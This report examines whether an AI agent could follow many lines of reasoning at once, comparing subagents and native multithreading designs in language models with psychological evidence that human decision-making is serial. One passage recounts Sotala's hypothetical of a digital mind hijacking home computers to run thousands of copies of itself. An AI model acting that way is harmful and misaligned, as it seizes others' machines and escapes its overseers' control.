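# Parallel lines of reasoning in a single AI agent: subagents, native multithreading and the serial human mind

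## The idea of an agent that follows many lines of reasoning at once

A superagent is a hypothetical actor that sets and reaches goals far more efficiently and reliably than any single human. It need not be cleverer than people in every way, despite the word's similarity to "superintelligence". Most of its defining abilities resemble good working habits, such as keeping to a plan, catching foreseeable mistakes and losing no time to hesitation. But a superagent might also follow many lines of reasoning at the same time, whereas a person thinks about one thing and then the next.

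The claim in this form comes from "Possible Principles of Superagency", which a writer called Mariven posted to LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. LessWrong's *Agency*, the forum's index of posts on the subject, dates it to 10 January 2026. Mariven lists ten properties that could make an actor superagentic, the fifth of which is parallelization, and sets no exact threshold for qualifying. At least one of the other properties depends on parallelization. Under foresight, Mariven imagines an agent with a background process that constantly looks for errors in its plans, which is a second line of reasoning running alongside the first.

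Mariven uses "superagency" to describe how well an actor pursues its ends, whatever the actor consists of. Other writers use the term for a society in which AI makes large numbers of people more capable, and some call any agent made up of smaller agents a "superagent", however weak the whole may be.

### What Principle 5 claims

The paragraph on parallelization contains four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

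Mariven starts from the claim that humans have a single thread of serial cognition. On this view, people can keep a few things going in the background, and can usually walk and talk at once, but they can follow only one continuous line of reasoning at a time. Mariven offers this as common experience, though it is an empirical claim on which psychologists have a great deal of evidence.

Mariven then describes two ways a machine might do better. A superagent could start subagents, which are separate running instances of a model that each do part of the work, and monitor them all. Or it could process several streams of thought itself. Mariven judges that one of these approaches suits the architectures of present AI systems better than the other.

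Mariven calls this route "the multithreading approach", and almost certainly means the subagents. Mariven has just called the subagents' tasks "virtual threads", and uses "though" to contrast the multithreading approach with a single model that has several streams. The term is confusing because in computing, a thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others inside one program and shares its memory, which is closer to the single model.

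In this report, a thread is one line of reasoning with its own working state and next step. Delegation means getting parallel threads by starting subagents, while native multithreading means getting them within one model's own generation, without separate agents. An agent or thread that starts others and receives their results is their parent.

Mariven's examples make delegation look easier than it often is. The subagents do data entry, draft a reply to a letter, plan a schedule and work on a technical problem, and none needs to know what the others find out. The parts of a large goal are seldom so independent. When they depend on each other, it matters a great deal what each thread can learn about the others, and how soon.

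The principle also shifts from thinking to acting. Mariven observes that people have one face and two hands, while an agent could have thousands of each. That is true, but it does not establish the more interesting claim that the agent could follow thousands of lines of reasoning. A web server answers thousands of people at once, and nobody credits it with thousands of lines of reasoning. Some of the human limits that Mariven mentions are also bodily. A person cannot say two different sentences at once, for example, because a person has only one mouth.

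In January 2026, Mariven expected that the first superagents would probably be one or more humans with AI systems working for them, because humans still had some properties vital to agency that AIs had not fully acquired. A well-organised cluster of AIs could also qualify in principle. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, a programmer describes from experience how the person in charge of several agents becomes the slow serial component. Starting another agent takes only a keystroke or a sentence, but that one person has to check what it brings back and reconcile it with whatever the other agents changed. If Mariven is right about both human seriality and the make-up of early superagents, those superagents will do many pieces of work in parallel but make their final judgements one at a time.

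### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea of an agent that follows many lines of reasoning at once is older than today's AI agents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that a greater-than-human intellect could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", as quoted from Bostrom in the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry.

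Delegation to subagents is similar to the collective form, on a modest scale. Native multithreading fits the scheme less well, because it involves a single intellect that follows more lines of reasoning at once, without necessarily following any of them faster or more deeply.

Following many lines of reasoning at once can seem a poor substitute for following one line faster. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide suggests that a fast intelligence could do anything a comparable collective could do, at least as well, because it doesn't have to divide the task and has less communication overhead. The one possible exception it gives is the variety of knowledge and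 approaches in a group, though a single fast mind could also vary its approach over time. This raises the question of why an agent should use parallel threads.

One answer is that greater speed may not be available. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, pointed out that computing power had recently grown more by adding parallel processors than by making each one faster. A digital mind on such hardware might not think any faster than a human. Sotala expected the extra capacity to act more like a larger working memory, which would let the mind pursue more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision. This idea is close to native multithreading and predates Mariven's post by fourteen years.

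Sotala also described a form of delegation, in which a digital mind copies itself. It can do this quickly and needs only the hardware to run each copy. Sotala imagined a mind that hijacks home computers about as well as the best malware operators of 2012 did. If each machine had a hundred times the power of a 2012 computer, and the mind needed 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, it could run some 12,000 copies of itself. The figure rests on guesses, but it illustrates how the number of copies grows with the number of machines, while the number of trains of thought inside one mind depends on how that mind works.

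### How a language model produces text

How that mind works is now a more concrete question than in 2012, because most current AI agents have at their core a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is the text it can take into account at a given moment. One run of the network over that context is a forward pass, which ordinarily produces a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again.

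If $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, the model supplies $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these terms. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the model cannot write the hundredth before the ninety-ninth. Models that "reason" also generate text this way, writing out intermediate steps, attempts and corrections before the answer. Each step becomes part of the context for the next, so a model's reasoning is, to a first approximation, a single sequence of text.

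A language model can store its attention state to avoid reprocessing the whole context for every new token. Attention lets the model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. At each layer, every token gets two lists of numbers: a key, which determines how strongly later tokens draw on it, and a value, which is the information they receive when they do. Later text does not alter the keys and values of earlier text, so the software computes them once and keeps them in the key-value cache, or KV cache. This cache is the nearest thing a language model has to the working state of a thread. Copying it gives a second thread everything the first had up to that point. If two threads can read one cache, each can draw on the other's work.

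LessWrong contributors define agency as acting effectively in an environment to achieve one's goals, so a model that only completes text is not yet an agent. Developers give it a way to act by connecting it to a program that runs in a loop. The model writes a request, such as a web search or a command, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the context. The model continues from there, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

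This loop is as serial as human thought is in Mariven's account. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an advanced coding agent is still a chat model. It exchanges messages with its user, its tools, its subagents and itself in a single stream, and each message has to end before another can start. The agent therefore cannot act while it reads or take in new information while it writes, and the paper describes such a model as "blocked" most of the time. The arithmetic inside a forward pass is massively parallel, and so, as Sotala notes, is the activity of the human brain. In both cases, any seriality is in the line of reasoning rather than in the processes that produce it.

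### Parallel threads and rapid switching

Two threads run in parallel if both advance at the same time. An agent switches between threads if only one advances at any moment while the state of the others is stored. The two can look alike. For example, a chess master who plays thirty opponents in one evening has thirty games in progress, but switches between them, thinking about one board, making a move, and walking to the next.

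If two problems each need ten minutes of thought, an agent that switches between them needs twenty minutes, plus any time lost to switching, while an agent that thinks about both in parallel needs ten. Mariven conflates switching with parallel thinking in explaining that people parallelize poorly because they cannot switch context effectively. Poor switching does slow a serial thinker, but a person who could switch instantly and forget nothing would still follow only one line of reasoning at a time.

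Switching between tasks is often good enough. When a task consists mostly of waiting for an email, a delivery or the end of an experiment, a serial agent can work on something else in the meantime and finish almost as soon as a parallel one. Parallel reasoning saves time when the thinking itself takes long.

The same test applies to AI systems, and a system with several subagents can still fail it. A parent agent that waits for each subagent's report before starting the next is delegating, but not in parallel. A single model that writes a paragraph about one subtask and then a paragraph about another is switching between them. A model that produces the next token for each of four streams in one forward pass is advancing four threads at once.

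### Four designs for one task

Suppose an agent has to plan a one-day conference. It must find a venue, line up speakers, keep to a budget and draw up a programme. These tasks overlap, because the price of the hall limits the speakers' fees and the programme depends on who accepts. The venue search soon finds that the only affordable hall is free on Thursday, but the speaker the organisers most want can come only on Friday. An agent with a single stream would find the hall first and have Thursday in its context when it turned to the speakers. If four threads handle the tasks at once, when the agent discovers the clash depends on the design.

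In the first design the four threads are subagents. The parent writes instructions for each, and each starts with its own context, which contains little besides those instructions. If the organiser said an hour earlier that last year's hotel was a disaster, the venue subagent has that information only if the parent included it. While they work, the subagents have no access to one another's contexts, so the speakers subagent might invite its star for Friday while the venue subagent is booking Thursday. The parent can notice the clash once both reports are in. It receives only what the reports contain, and they may leave out which halls the venue subagent rejected and why. A designer can reduce these problems with a shared file or a message channel, but a finding then reaches another subagent only when one subagent writes it down and the other reads it.

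Isolated branches avoid the thin briefing. They are native threads: one model writes a list of subtasks and then a marker that tells the software to split. Xie and Lian (2026), in *Adaptive parallel reasoning*, describe the usual procedure. The software sends each subtask off as an independent request, the branches generate text concurrently until each one ends or reaches a length limit, and the main thread waits for the last of them. Every branch inherits the whole text up to the split, including the remark about the hotel. If $x$ is that common text, branch $h$ generates its tokens from

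$$p\big(y^{(h)}_t \mid x,\; y^{(h)}_{<t}\big),$$

and nothing from any other branch appears in the formula. The speakers branch can therefore go on building a plan around Friday long after the venue branch has written "Thursday". The clash comes to light at the join, when the branches' results return to the main thread.

The main thread gets the branches' actual text, which is fuller than a subagent's report. Xie and Lian distinguish two ways of handing it over. In ThreadWeaver, a system that Lian co-led, the software joins the branches' texts and the model processes them again as one continuous passage. In Multiverse, the software keeps the KV caches that the branches have already built and joins them into one. Either way, the main thread can look up why the venue branch turned down the cheaper hall across town. But the speakers branch has already worked on the wrong day by then, and the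 main thread has to fix the mistake itself.

Mutually visible streams remove that delay. Here too one model generates all the threads, but each can read the others while they are still in progress. In the scheme of Su and colleagues, the streams form the columns of a table and each forward pass fills in one row, with a token or a blank for every stream. A token in row $t$ can depend on everything in earlier rows, in any column:

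$$p\big(y^{(h)}_t \mid y^{(1)}_{<t},\, \dots,\, y^{(H)}_{<t}\big),$$

where $H$ is the number of streams. Once the venue stream has written "Thursday", the word is available to the speakers stream from the next row on, perhaps before it has finished its sentence about Friday. Only tokens in the same row are out of reach, since the model produces them together. Access is no guarantee of use, however. The speakers stream can draw on the word, and whether it does depends on what the model has learned to attend to.

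Su and colleagues assign their streams to roles, such as the user's input, the model's thinking and its reply. The conference example would need one stream per subtask, which is closer to two other systems that Xie and Lian describe. In Group Think, several reasoning threads adapt to each other's partial progress token by token. In Hogwild! Inference, several workers write into a shared KV cache and divide the work among themselves without a fixed protocol. A worker in such a system could drop the search for Friday speakers midway and start looking for Thursday ones.

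Superposed threads are the most speculative of the four designs. Subagents, branches and streams each have their own text, but superposed threads would share even the activations, the long lists of numbers the network computes as it processes a token. These lists can be added together, and if they are different enough, later layers of the network can still pick out each one. A model might therefore carry half-formed views of the hall, the speakers, the costs and the timetable in one internal state. The nearest working example that Su and colleagues mention is Moshi, a speech model that adds up the representations of the user's speech, its own speech and a stream of content tokens, so that the network receives a single combined input at each time step. However, combining streams of input, as Moshi does, is very different from combining four lines of reasoning.

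In a superposed planner, the finding about Thursday would already be in the numbers used to reason about speakers, so it could influence that reasoning within a single forward pass, without any message being sent. Of the four designs, this one shares information fastest but with the least control. With no boundary between the threads, the hall's price could just as easily distort the estimate of a speaker's fee. Psychologists call this kind of interference cross-talk. With enough of it, the threads no longer have separate working states, and the model may be following one confused line of reasoning instead of four.

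## How serial human reasoning is

Cross-talk is one of several problems that psychologists have found in people who try to do two things at once. Nearly a century of this research bears directly on Mariven's claim that humans have a single thread of serial cognition. The evidence supports the claim fairly well for the moment when a person decides how to respond to something, but there is much less evidence about long trains of thought.

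### Two quick tasks

In the standard experiment, a person hears a tone and classifies it as high or low. A moment later a letter appears, and the person classifies it as an X or an O. The person responds to both as fast as possible, and the experimenter varies the gap between the tone and the letter. If people could do both tasks at once without difficulty, the gap would not affect how quickly they responded to the letter.

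When people have to respond to two stimuli, they respond more slowly to the second if it comes soon after the first. In an experiment that Hirsch and Koch (2024) describe in *Advancing an account of hierarchical dual-task control*, people took 737 milliseconds (ms) on average to respond to a letter that came 100 ms after a tone, 525 ms when the gap was 400 ms, and 444 ms when it was 800 ms. The gap usually has little effect on how long people take to respond to the first stimulus. Psychologists call the delay in the second response the psychological refractory period effect, and Janczyk and Kunde (2020) credit it to work that Telford published in 1931.

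The delay appears even when people use different body parts to respond to the two tasks, such as a voice and a hand, or a foot and a hand (Otermans, Parton and Szameitat, 2021, *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking*). So this limit, unlike having only one mouth, seems to lie somewhere between the senses and the muscles.

### The bottleneck model

The most influential explanation divides each task into three stages: perceiving the stimulus, choosing a response and carrying it out. The first and last stages can overlap with any stage of the other task, but the middle stage, called the central bottleneck, handles only one task at a time. If the letter arrives while the person is still choosing a response to the tone, they can't start choosing a response to the letter until they have finished.

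Welford proposed a bottleneck of this kind in 1952, and *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) is the best-known modern statement of the idea. Pashler concluded that the bottleneck covers the choice of actions, probably memory retrieval in general, and certain other mental operations. Memory retrieval matters here because reasoning constantly relies on it.

The model is precise enough to write down. Let $A$ be the time that perception takes, $B$ the time for choosing a response and $C$ the time for the movement, with a subscript for the first or second task, and let $g$ be the gap between the two stimuli. The person finishes choosing the first response $A_1 + B_1$ after the first stimulus, which is $A_1 + B_1 - g$ after the second. The person finishes perceiving the second stimulus $A_2$ after it appears. Choosing the second response can begin only when both of these are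 over, so the second response time is

$$RT_2 = \max(A_1 + B_1 - g,\; A_2) + B_2 + C_2.$$

Suppose that in both tasks perception takes 100 ms, choosing takes 150 ms and moving takes 100 ms, so either task alone takes 350 ms. If the two stimuli appear together, the second task is ready for the central stage after 100 ms but can't enter it until the first task leaves it at 250 ms, so the second response takes 250 + 150 + 100 = 500 ms. Each millisecond of gap between the stimuli shortens the wait by a millisecond. If the gap is 150 ms or more, the second task doesn't have to wait, and its response takes 350 ms.

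Real data don't fit the model with fixed stage lengths exactly. In the experiment with the tone and the letter, the second response time fell by 212 ms as the gap grew from 100 to 400 ms, where the model allows a fall of up to 300 ms. It fell by another 81 ms as the gap grew to 800 ms. One likely reason is that the stages vary in length from trial to trial. Hirsch, Koch and Bock (2026), in *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts*, point out that two tasks separated by the same gap can overlap on one trial and not on the next, and averaging such trials would round off the corner in the curve. They found that the interval from the first response to the second stimulus predicted the second response time better than the gap did, and that the relation had a distinct breakpoint.

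The formula also implies that blurring the letter has less effect at short gaps. If the blur makes the letter take 50 ms longer to perceive, the response comes 50 ms later at a long gap. At a gap of zero, it comes no later, because the person does the extra perceiving during time that would otherwise be spent waiting. Making the choice about the letter harder, by contrast, delays the response by the full extra time at every gap. Researchers can use predictions like these to work out which stage is the bottleneck.

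### Switching tasks and keeping one's place

A serial thinker with two problems has to switch between them, which takes time. In a task-switching experiment, people see one stimulus at a time and either repeat the task from the last trial or do a different one. They are usually slower and less accurate after a change. Hirsch and Koch's 2026 paper with Bock gives two explanations. People may need time to load the new task's rules into working memory, the small store of information they keep ready for use, or the previous trial may have left the old rules active and the new ones suppressed. Janczyk and Kunde add that merely having two tasks on the go makes performance worse than repeating a single task.

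The delay when people switch tasks is weak evidence that thinking is serial, because a parallel system could also be slow to take up a new task. Hirsch and colleagues found some evidence that this delay is separate from the limit on doing two tasks at once. They had 44 people do pairs of tasks in quick succession, classifying digits as odd or even and letters as vowels or consonants. The second response was slower when the gap between tasks was short, and slower when the second task differed from the first. But switching added about the same delay whether or not the two tasks overlapped. The researchers consider two explanations. Selecting a task and selecting a response may depend on different processes, or both may draw on one limited resource at different moments.

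A person who switches from one line of reasoning to another also has to remember where the first one stopped. *Artificial Stupidity* repeats the psychologist George Miller's classic estimate that working memory holds about seven concepts, give or take two, which leaves little room for several half-finished arguments.

Otermans and colleagues tested whether coordinating two tasks uses up working memory. People memorised a series of five to seven letters, did a short block of quick tasks, either singly or in overlapping pairs, and then tried to recall the letters in order. They recalled fewer after the paired tasks. This could be because two tasks are more work than one, but two further experiments, which varied the difficulty of the paired tasks, also supported the conclusion that coordination itself uses working memory. Otermans and colleagues interpreted the results using a theory that attention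 goes entirely to one task at a time and that memories fade unless attention keeps returning to them. On this theory, deciding which task goes next takes attention away from remembering the letters. Someone who alternates between two lines of reasoning may therefore forget parts of both.

### Whether the second task really waits

A strict bottleneck is only one explanation of the refractory period. In capacity-sharing models, the central stage can work on both tasks at once, but more slowly on each, and this can produce exactly the same delay as a strict bottleneck.

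In the worked example, suppose the stimuli appear together and the two tasks share the central stage equally. Each choice takes 300 ms instead of 150 ms, so both choices finish at 400 ms and both responses come at 500 ms. When there is a gap between the stimuli, the first task has the central stage to itself until the second is ready for it, and then they share it. The results are as follows.

| Gap (ms) | First response, strict bottleneck (ms) | First response, equal sharing (ms) | Second response, either model (ms) |
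|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 500 | 500 |
| 50 | 350 | 450 | 450 |
| 100 | 350 | 400 | 400 |
| 150 | 350 | 350 | 350 |

Only the first response distinguishes the models, and in most experiments it hardly slows down. This is evidence against equal sharing, but it doesn't rule out unequal sharing. Experimenters typically tell people to respond to the tasks in a given order, so people may give nearly all their capacity to the first. A strict bottleneck is the extreme case in which the first task gets all of it. *Two sources of task prioritization* (Hoffmann, Pieczykolan and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Miller, Ulrich and Rolke in which people processed the tasks more in parallel when short gaps between them were especially common, which shouldn't happen if the mechanism is fixed.

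Hoffmann and colleagues found another problem for the strict model. In the formula, $B_2$ and $C_2$ add the same amount at every gap, so the extra delay at short gaps shouldn't depend on which part of the body makes the second response. They tested 72 people, using eye movements, spoken words and key presses as responses. When the first response was an eye movement, the extra delay differed depending on whether the second was a spoken word or a key press. They concluded that people divide their capacity flexibly, partly according to the kind of movement each task needs.

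Capacity sharing matters less to the comparison with a superagent than it might seem to, because it would help a person little. Someone who advanced two lines of reasoning at half speed each would have more than one thread, but as the table shows, the second answer would come no sooner than under a strict bottleneck, and the first would come later.

Cross-talk is another problem for the strict model. If the first task calls for pressing the right-hand key and the second for saying "left", the conflict can impair the first response, even though the model says the person hasn't yet begun to choose the second. Hommel found effects of this kind, which psychologists call backward cross-talk because the later task affects the earlier one. Some of the work towards the second response must therefore start earlier than the strict model allows. Perhaps the letter or word in the second task automatically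 brings a response to mind, and the bottleneck applies only to settling on that response.

Meyer and Kieras, in *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997), went further and argued that people can choose two responses at once but usually decide against it. In their model, EPIC, each task is a set of if-then rules, and a person can apply several sets simultaneously. Separate supervising rules can suspend the second task at a convenient point and resume it later, for example to avoid cross-talk between the tasks. On this account, the delay in the second task is a policy that people could relax if they had good reason to.

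Byrne and Anderson (2001) modeled the refractory period with a serial central stage, including subtle results that EPIC had explained with a parallel one. Their model, ACT-R/PM, runs vision, movement and cognition in parallel, but each is essentially serial. If serial and parallel theories of central processing both fit these reaction times, the standard experiment can't show which is right. Experiments with practice seemed a better way to find out.

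### What practice changes

If taking the tasks in turn is only a policy, people with enough training and motivation should be able to drop it. Schumacher and colleagues, in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (2001), reported that some people do. Participants responded to a visual task by hand and an auditory task by voice. After a fairly modest amount of practice, "at least some participants" could do both together with almost no loss of performance, though others may never have managed it.

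*Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2004) replied to the paper, arguing that design flaws in such experiments could have hidden the interference. Two experiments that reduced these flaws found statistically significant interference. More recently, the psychologist Torsten Schubert and colleagues had people repeat two tasks over up to twelve days. The participants became faster at both and stopped making errors, but according to Carrier Management (2026), a trade publication that covered the study, the underlying processes still did not run completely in parallel.

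The bottleneck formula helps to explain how performance could look nearly perfect while the central stage remained serial. Suppose practice cuts the time for choosing a response from 150 to 20 ms and changes nothing else. Each task then takes 220 ms by itself. If the stimuli appear together, the second response takes 240 ms, so the delay has shrunk from 150 ms to 20. If the second stimulus also takes 20 ms longer to perceive than the first, the delay disappears, because the central stage is free when the second task reaches it. A small or absent delay is therefore poor evidence that people choose two responses at once.

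Practice also makes people better at coordinating tasks. *Cognitive control and meta-control in dual-task coordination* (Strobach, 2023) describes experiments in which one group practised a visual and an auditory task together for six sessions, while another group practised them only separately. In a seventh session, when everyone did both at once, the first group responded faster in the auditory task. Some of the advantage carried over to tasks that neither group had practised. Strobach and Schubert propose that people learn to load both sets of rules into working memory before the trial begins, which lets them move quickly from one choice to the next. If so, much of what looks like parallel processing in a trained person would be very fast switching.

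The evidence above doesn't rule out choosing two responses at once, and some highly trained people may do it with some pairs of tasks. But practice has left them almost nothing to decide in those tasks, which is seldom true for someone working through an unfamiliar problem.

### Ten bits per second

The best-known recent argument about the limits of human thought concerns its speed. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. To measure a person's rate, they ask how much uncertainty there is about which action the person will take, and subtract whatever part of it is irrelevant to the task:

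$$I = H(A) - H(A \mid C).$$

Here $H(A)$ is the entropy, or average uncertainty, of the actions, and $H(A \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains once you know the task and everything that has happened so far. When a person makes no errors, $H(A \mid C)$ is zero. A typist's keystrokes count, for instance, but the force of each keystroke does not.

An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which makes the rate 10 bits per second. This rate may reflect the speed of the fingers more than that of the mind, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats that separate taking information in from acting on it. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so the champion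 took in 65 bits at roughly 12 bits per second. Someone who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds managed about 18 bits per second. The record holder for memorising binary digits recalled 1,467 of them after five minutes of study, or about 5 bits per second.

The figure of 10 bits per second is only a rough order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister's table lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for object recognition, though they argue that some of these figures are too high. These discrepancies are small next to the contrast that interests them, which is that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, over a hundred million times what the person seems to use.

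Critics have mostly objected to what the estimate leaves out. In a New York Times article (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei said that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would make the total vastly higher, but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) similarly notes that when a skilled solver turns one face of a Rubik's cube, the estimate counts the choice of turn but none of the rapid control of fingers and grip that carries it out. Jiang also points out that all the measurements come from behaviour, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings remains possible.

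Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, objected to earlier claims that humans process information at a constant rate, because those claims relied on simple choices between separate options rather than continuous activities. They argued that people can encode the predictable parts of what they see with almost no effort, and that researchers should measure how people process surprises.

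Even if the estimate is right, we can infer almost nothing from it about the number of threads, because one thread at 10 bits per second has the same overall rate as ten threads at one bit per second each. Zheng and Meister argue that people can follow only one strand of thought at a time, but they base this on the refractory period, how people listen to conversations and how chess players think. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Meister treats the limits on the rate of thought and the number of simultaneous thoughts as separate, saying that a thousand parallel thoughts, each at 10 bits per second, would make the gap between the senses and thought much smaller.

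### Following several conversations

Some people say they can follow as many as five conversations at once. This is hard to judge by introspection, because ordinary talk is predictable enough that a listener could catch parts of each conversation, guess the rest and sincerely believe they had heard everything. A fair test would play the conversations simultaneously and then ask about details in each that nobody could guess. Written conversations are easier to keep up with, because the messages stay on the screen and a person can switch between them.

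Most people at a noisy party can follow one conversation and lose the others. Zheng and Meister note that the brain picks out one speaker quite early, before it has divided the sound into words. The selection can't be complete, since people sometimes notice their own name in a conversation they were ignoring, but noticing a name requires much less than following an argument. Zheng and Meister also suggest that people might overestimate how much they can think about at once because they could turn to any of many thoughts in the next second, and this can feel like having them all together.

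Professional interpreters seem to be a better example of parallel reasoning, because they listen to one sentence while speaking their translation of the last. But all of this work is on a single speech, and translating two speakers at once would be a very different task.

Unconscious processing really is parallel, on an enormous scale. The retina sends out about a million signals at once, and some 10,000 modules in the visual cortex each analyse a small patch of the scene. A person can also stay upright, breathe and steer round a puddle while arguing about politics. These processes have their own inputs and outputs, but they are not lines of reasoning in the relevant sense, as none of them works step by step towards a conclusion that the person could use in a further argument. It is less clear what to make of solutions that come to mind after a break from a problem. The break may allow unconscious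 work on it, or may simply let the person forget a bad approach. (Patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected raise separate questions, about whether one person can contain two agents.)

### From key presses to long reasoning

In their review of human multitasking, Koch, Poljac and colleagues (2018) count anything from a key press to a multiplication as a task. Most experiments on the bottleneck use tasks closer to the key press, whereas someone deciding between two jobs may think for an hour. A limit on such brief tasks does not necessarily apply in the same form to longer reasoning.

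Over an hour, people could be less serial than the quick tasks suggest. If the central stage is busy for only 150 ms at a time, it could alternate between two problems several times a second, much as a computer with one processor runs many programs. People do switch very quickly in routine activities. Zheng and Meister mention that making tea involves 45 brief subtasks, and that a driver moves constantly between the road, the mirrors and the dashboard. But the kettle and the road are still there to look at when the person's attention returns, whereas a half-finished argument has to stay in working memory unless the person writes it down. Switching between two arguments several times a second would therefore probably ruin both.

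In another way, the quick tasks make people look more parallel than they are. In the worked example, the two tasks would take 700 ms one after the other and 500 ms if started together. The saving comes entirely from overlapping perception and movement with other stages. If choosing each answer took ten seconds of thought instead of 150 ms, and that thought occupied the central stage throughout, the two tasks would take 20.4 seconds one after the other and 20.2 seconds together, a saving of about one per cent. People could save more if long reasoning leaves breaks in the central stage, but those breaks are unlikely to be long if Pashler is right that memory retrieval also has to pass through the bottleneck.

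Direct evidence about extended thought is harder to find. Zheng and Meister cite research on chess, where even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Exploring many moves at once would be a great advantage under a time limit, so strong players would have every reason to learn to do it if they could. But much of what psychologists know about chess thinking comes from players who think aloud, and speech would be serial even if the thought behind it were not. The chess evidence is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the evidence from reaction times.

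This evidence supports a narrower claim than Mariven's. People can keep several lines of reasoning open, and they can perceive, move and carry out well-practised routines in parallel. But when two lines of reasoning both require fresh decisions, people normally have to alternate between them or divide a capacity so limited that the two together advance hardly faster than one would alone. Switching and forgetting usually slow progress further.

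## Why human reasoning is serial, and whether a machine would share the reason

A shortage of neurons is unlikely to be why people make decisions one at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that a fruit fly steers, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and that the human prefrontal cortex, which helps people plan and choose, has enough for 5,000 flies. A machine need not share the real reason if it is peculiar to brains, but if it applies to any network that learns many tasks, some ways of building a many-threaded agent would run into the same limit.

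### Four explanations

The natural explanation for the bottleneck in reaction times, that all deliberate thought passes through a central processor of fixed capacity, mostly restates the bottleneck. Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, warn that the reasoning is circular if psychologists infer a limited resource from the interference between tasks and then use that resource to explain the interference. They also ask why such a resource would exist. Zheng and Meister add that nobody has convincingly identified it in the brain.

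*On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, by Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, describes an experiment that Shaffer published in 1975 and that is also hard to explain with a central processor. People heard one stream of words while they saw another. After a little practice, they could repeat the words they heard while typing the words they saw reasonably well. But even after a lot of practice, they found it virtually impossible to type the words they heard while reading aloud the words they saw. Both pairs of tasks used the same eyes, ears, voices and hands. The second pair seems to be harder because taking dictation and reading aloud each require both the sounds and the spellings of words, so the two tasks compete for both. Repeating and copying might be direct enough to bypass a central processor, but psychologists usually regard reading as automatic too, so it should also bypass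 the processor.

Global workspace theory places the limit in a shared workspace instead. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others developed it into an account of brain activity. In this theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously and in parallel, competing for a workspace that broadcasts one content at a time to all the others, so that memory, speech and planning can work on the same thing. The theory plausibly describes how a parallel brain could produce a serial stream of thought, but it explains less clearly why the workspace couldn't broadcast two contents at once.

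Zheng and Meister suggest that the reason is evolutionary. Early nervous systems probably steered animals towards food and away from predators. An animal can move in only one direction at a time, so its brain had to deal with one path at a time. If human thought reuses this machinery to move among ideas, it may have inherited the same restriction. Zheng and Meister mention that parts of the cerebellum, a region long known for controlling movement, also take part in thinking, and that memory champions often imagine placing items along a familiar walk. This is some evidence that thought is related to navigation, but not that this is why thought is serial. But an animal that could compare several routes at once before setting off would presumably have had an advantage, even if it could take only one. Zheng and Meister also leave open how the brain enforces the restriction.

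The remaining explanation is that different tasks share representations, which are patterns of neural activity that stand for things such as the sound of a word. If two tasks need the same neurons to represent different things at the same time, the tasks interfere with each other, which is called cross-talk. The brain's control system prevents this by letting only one of the tasks proceed. On this view, control responds to the limit rather than causing it. Musslick and colleagues compare blaming control for the limit to blaming firefighters for fires because they are always at the scene.

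This account might also explain why a global workspace would hold only one content at a time. Musslick and Cohen argue that the more general a representation is, the more tasks use it and the more conflict it can cause. They apply the argument to working memory, but a workspace that broadcasts to the whole brain would be a more extreme case.

### Why networks share representations

Sharing representations between tasks causes trouble, but its main benefit is that it makes learning faster. A child who can already recognise written words can soon learn to press a different button for each one, because the task only requires connecting familiar words to buttons. If the new task used a separate representation, the child would have to learn to recognise the words again.

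Sharing representations also helps a network generalise. Musslick and Cohen give the example of birds, which nobody sees fly and lay eggs at the same moment. To learn that the same kind of animal does both, a learner needs a representation of birds that is active on both occasions.

Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, measured how sharing units between tasks affects a network's learning and multitasking. They trained the network for a simulated drone flying over an ocean with whales, dolphins and boats. It received a GPS position and a camera image, and could output a location in the image and a type of object. Each pairing of an input with an output was a task, so there were four. The researchers varied the percentage of hidden units (those between input and output) that the tasks shared. With more overlap,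 the network learned faster but made more errors when it did two tasks in a single forward pass. Some interference remained even with no overlap in these units.

They also varied how often the network practised two tasks at once, from never to 90% of the time. As this practice increased, the network learned more slowly and its representations of the tasks grew more distinct. Something similar may happen in people. Musslick and Cohen cite evidence that when people practise two tasks together, the separation of the tasks' representations in the brain predicts how much they improve.

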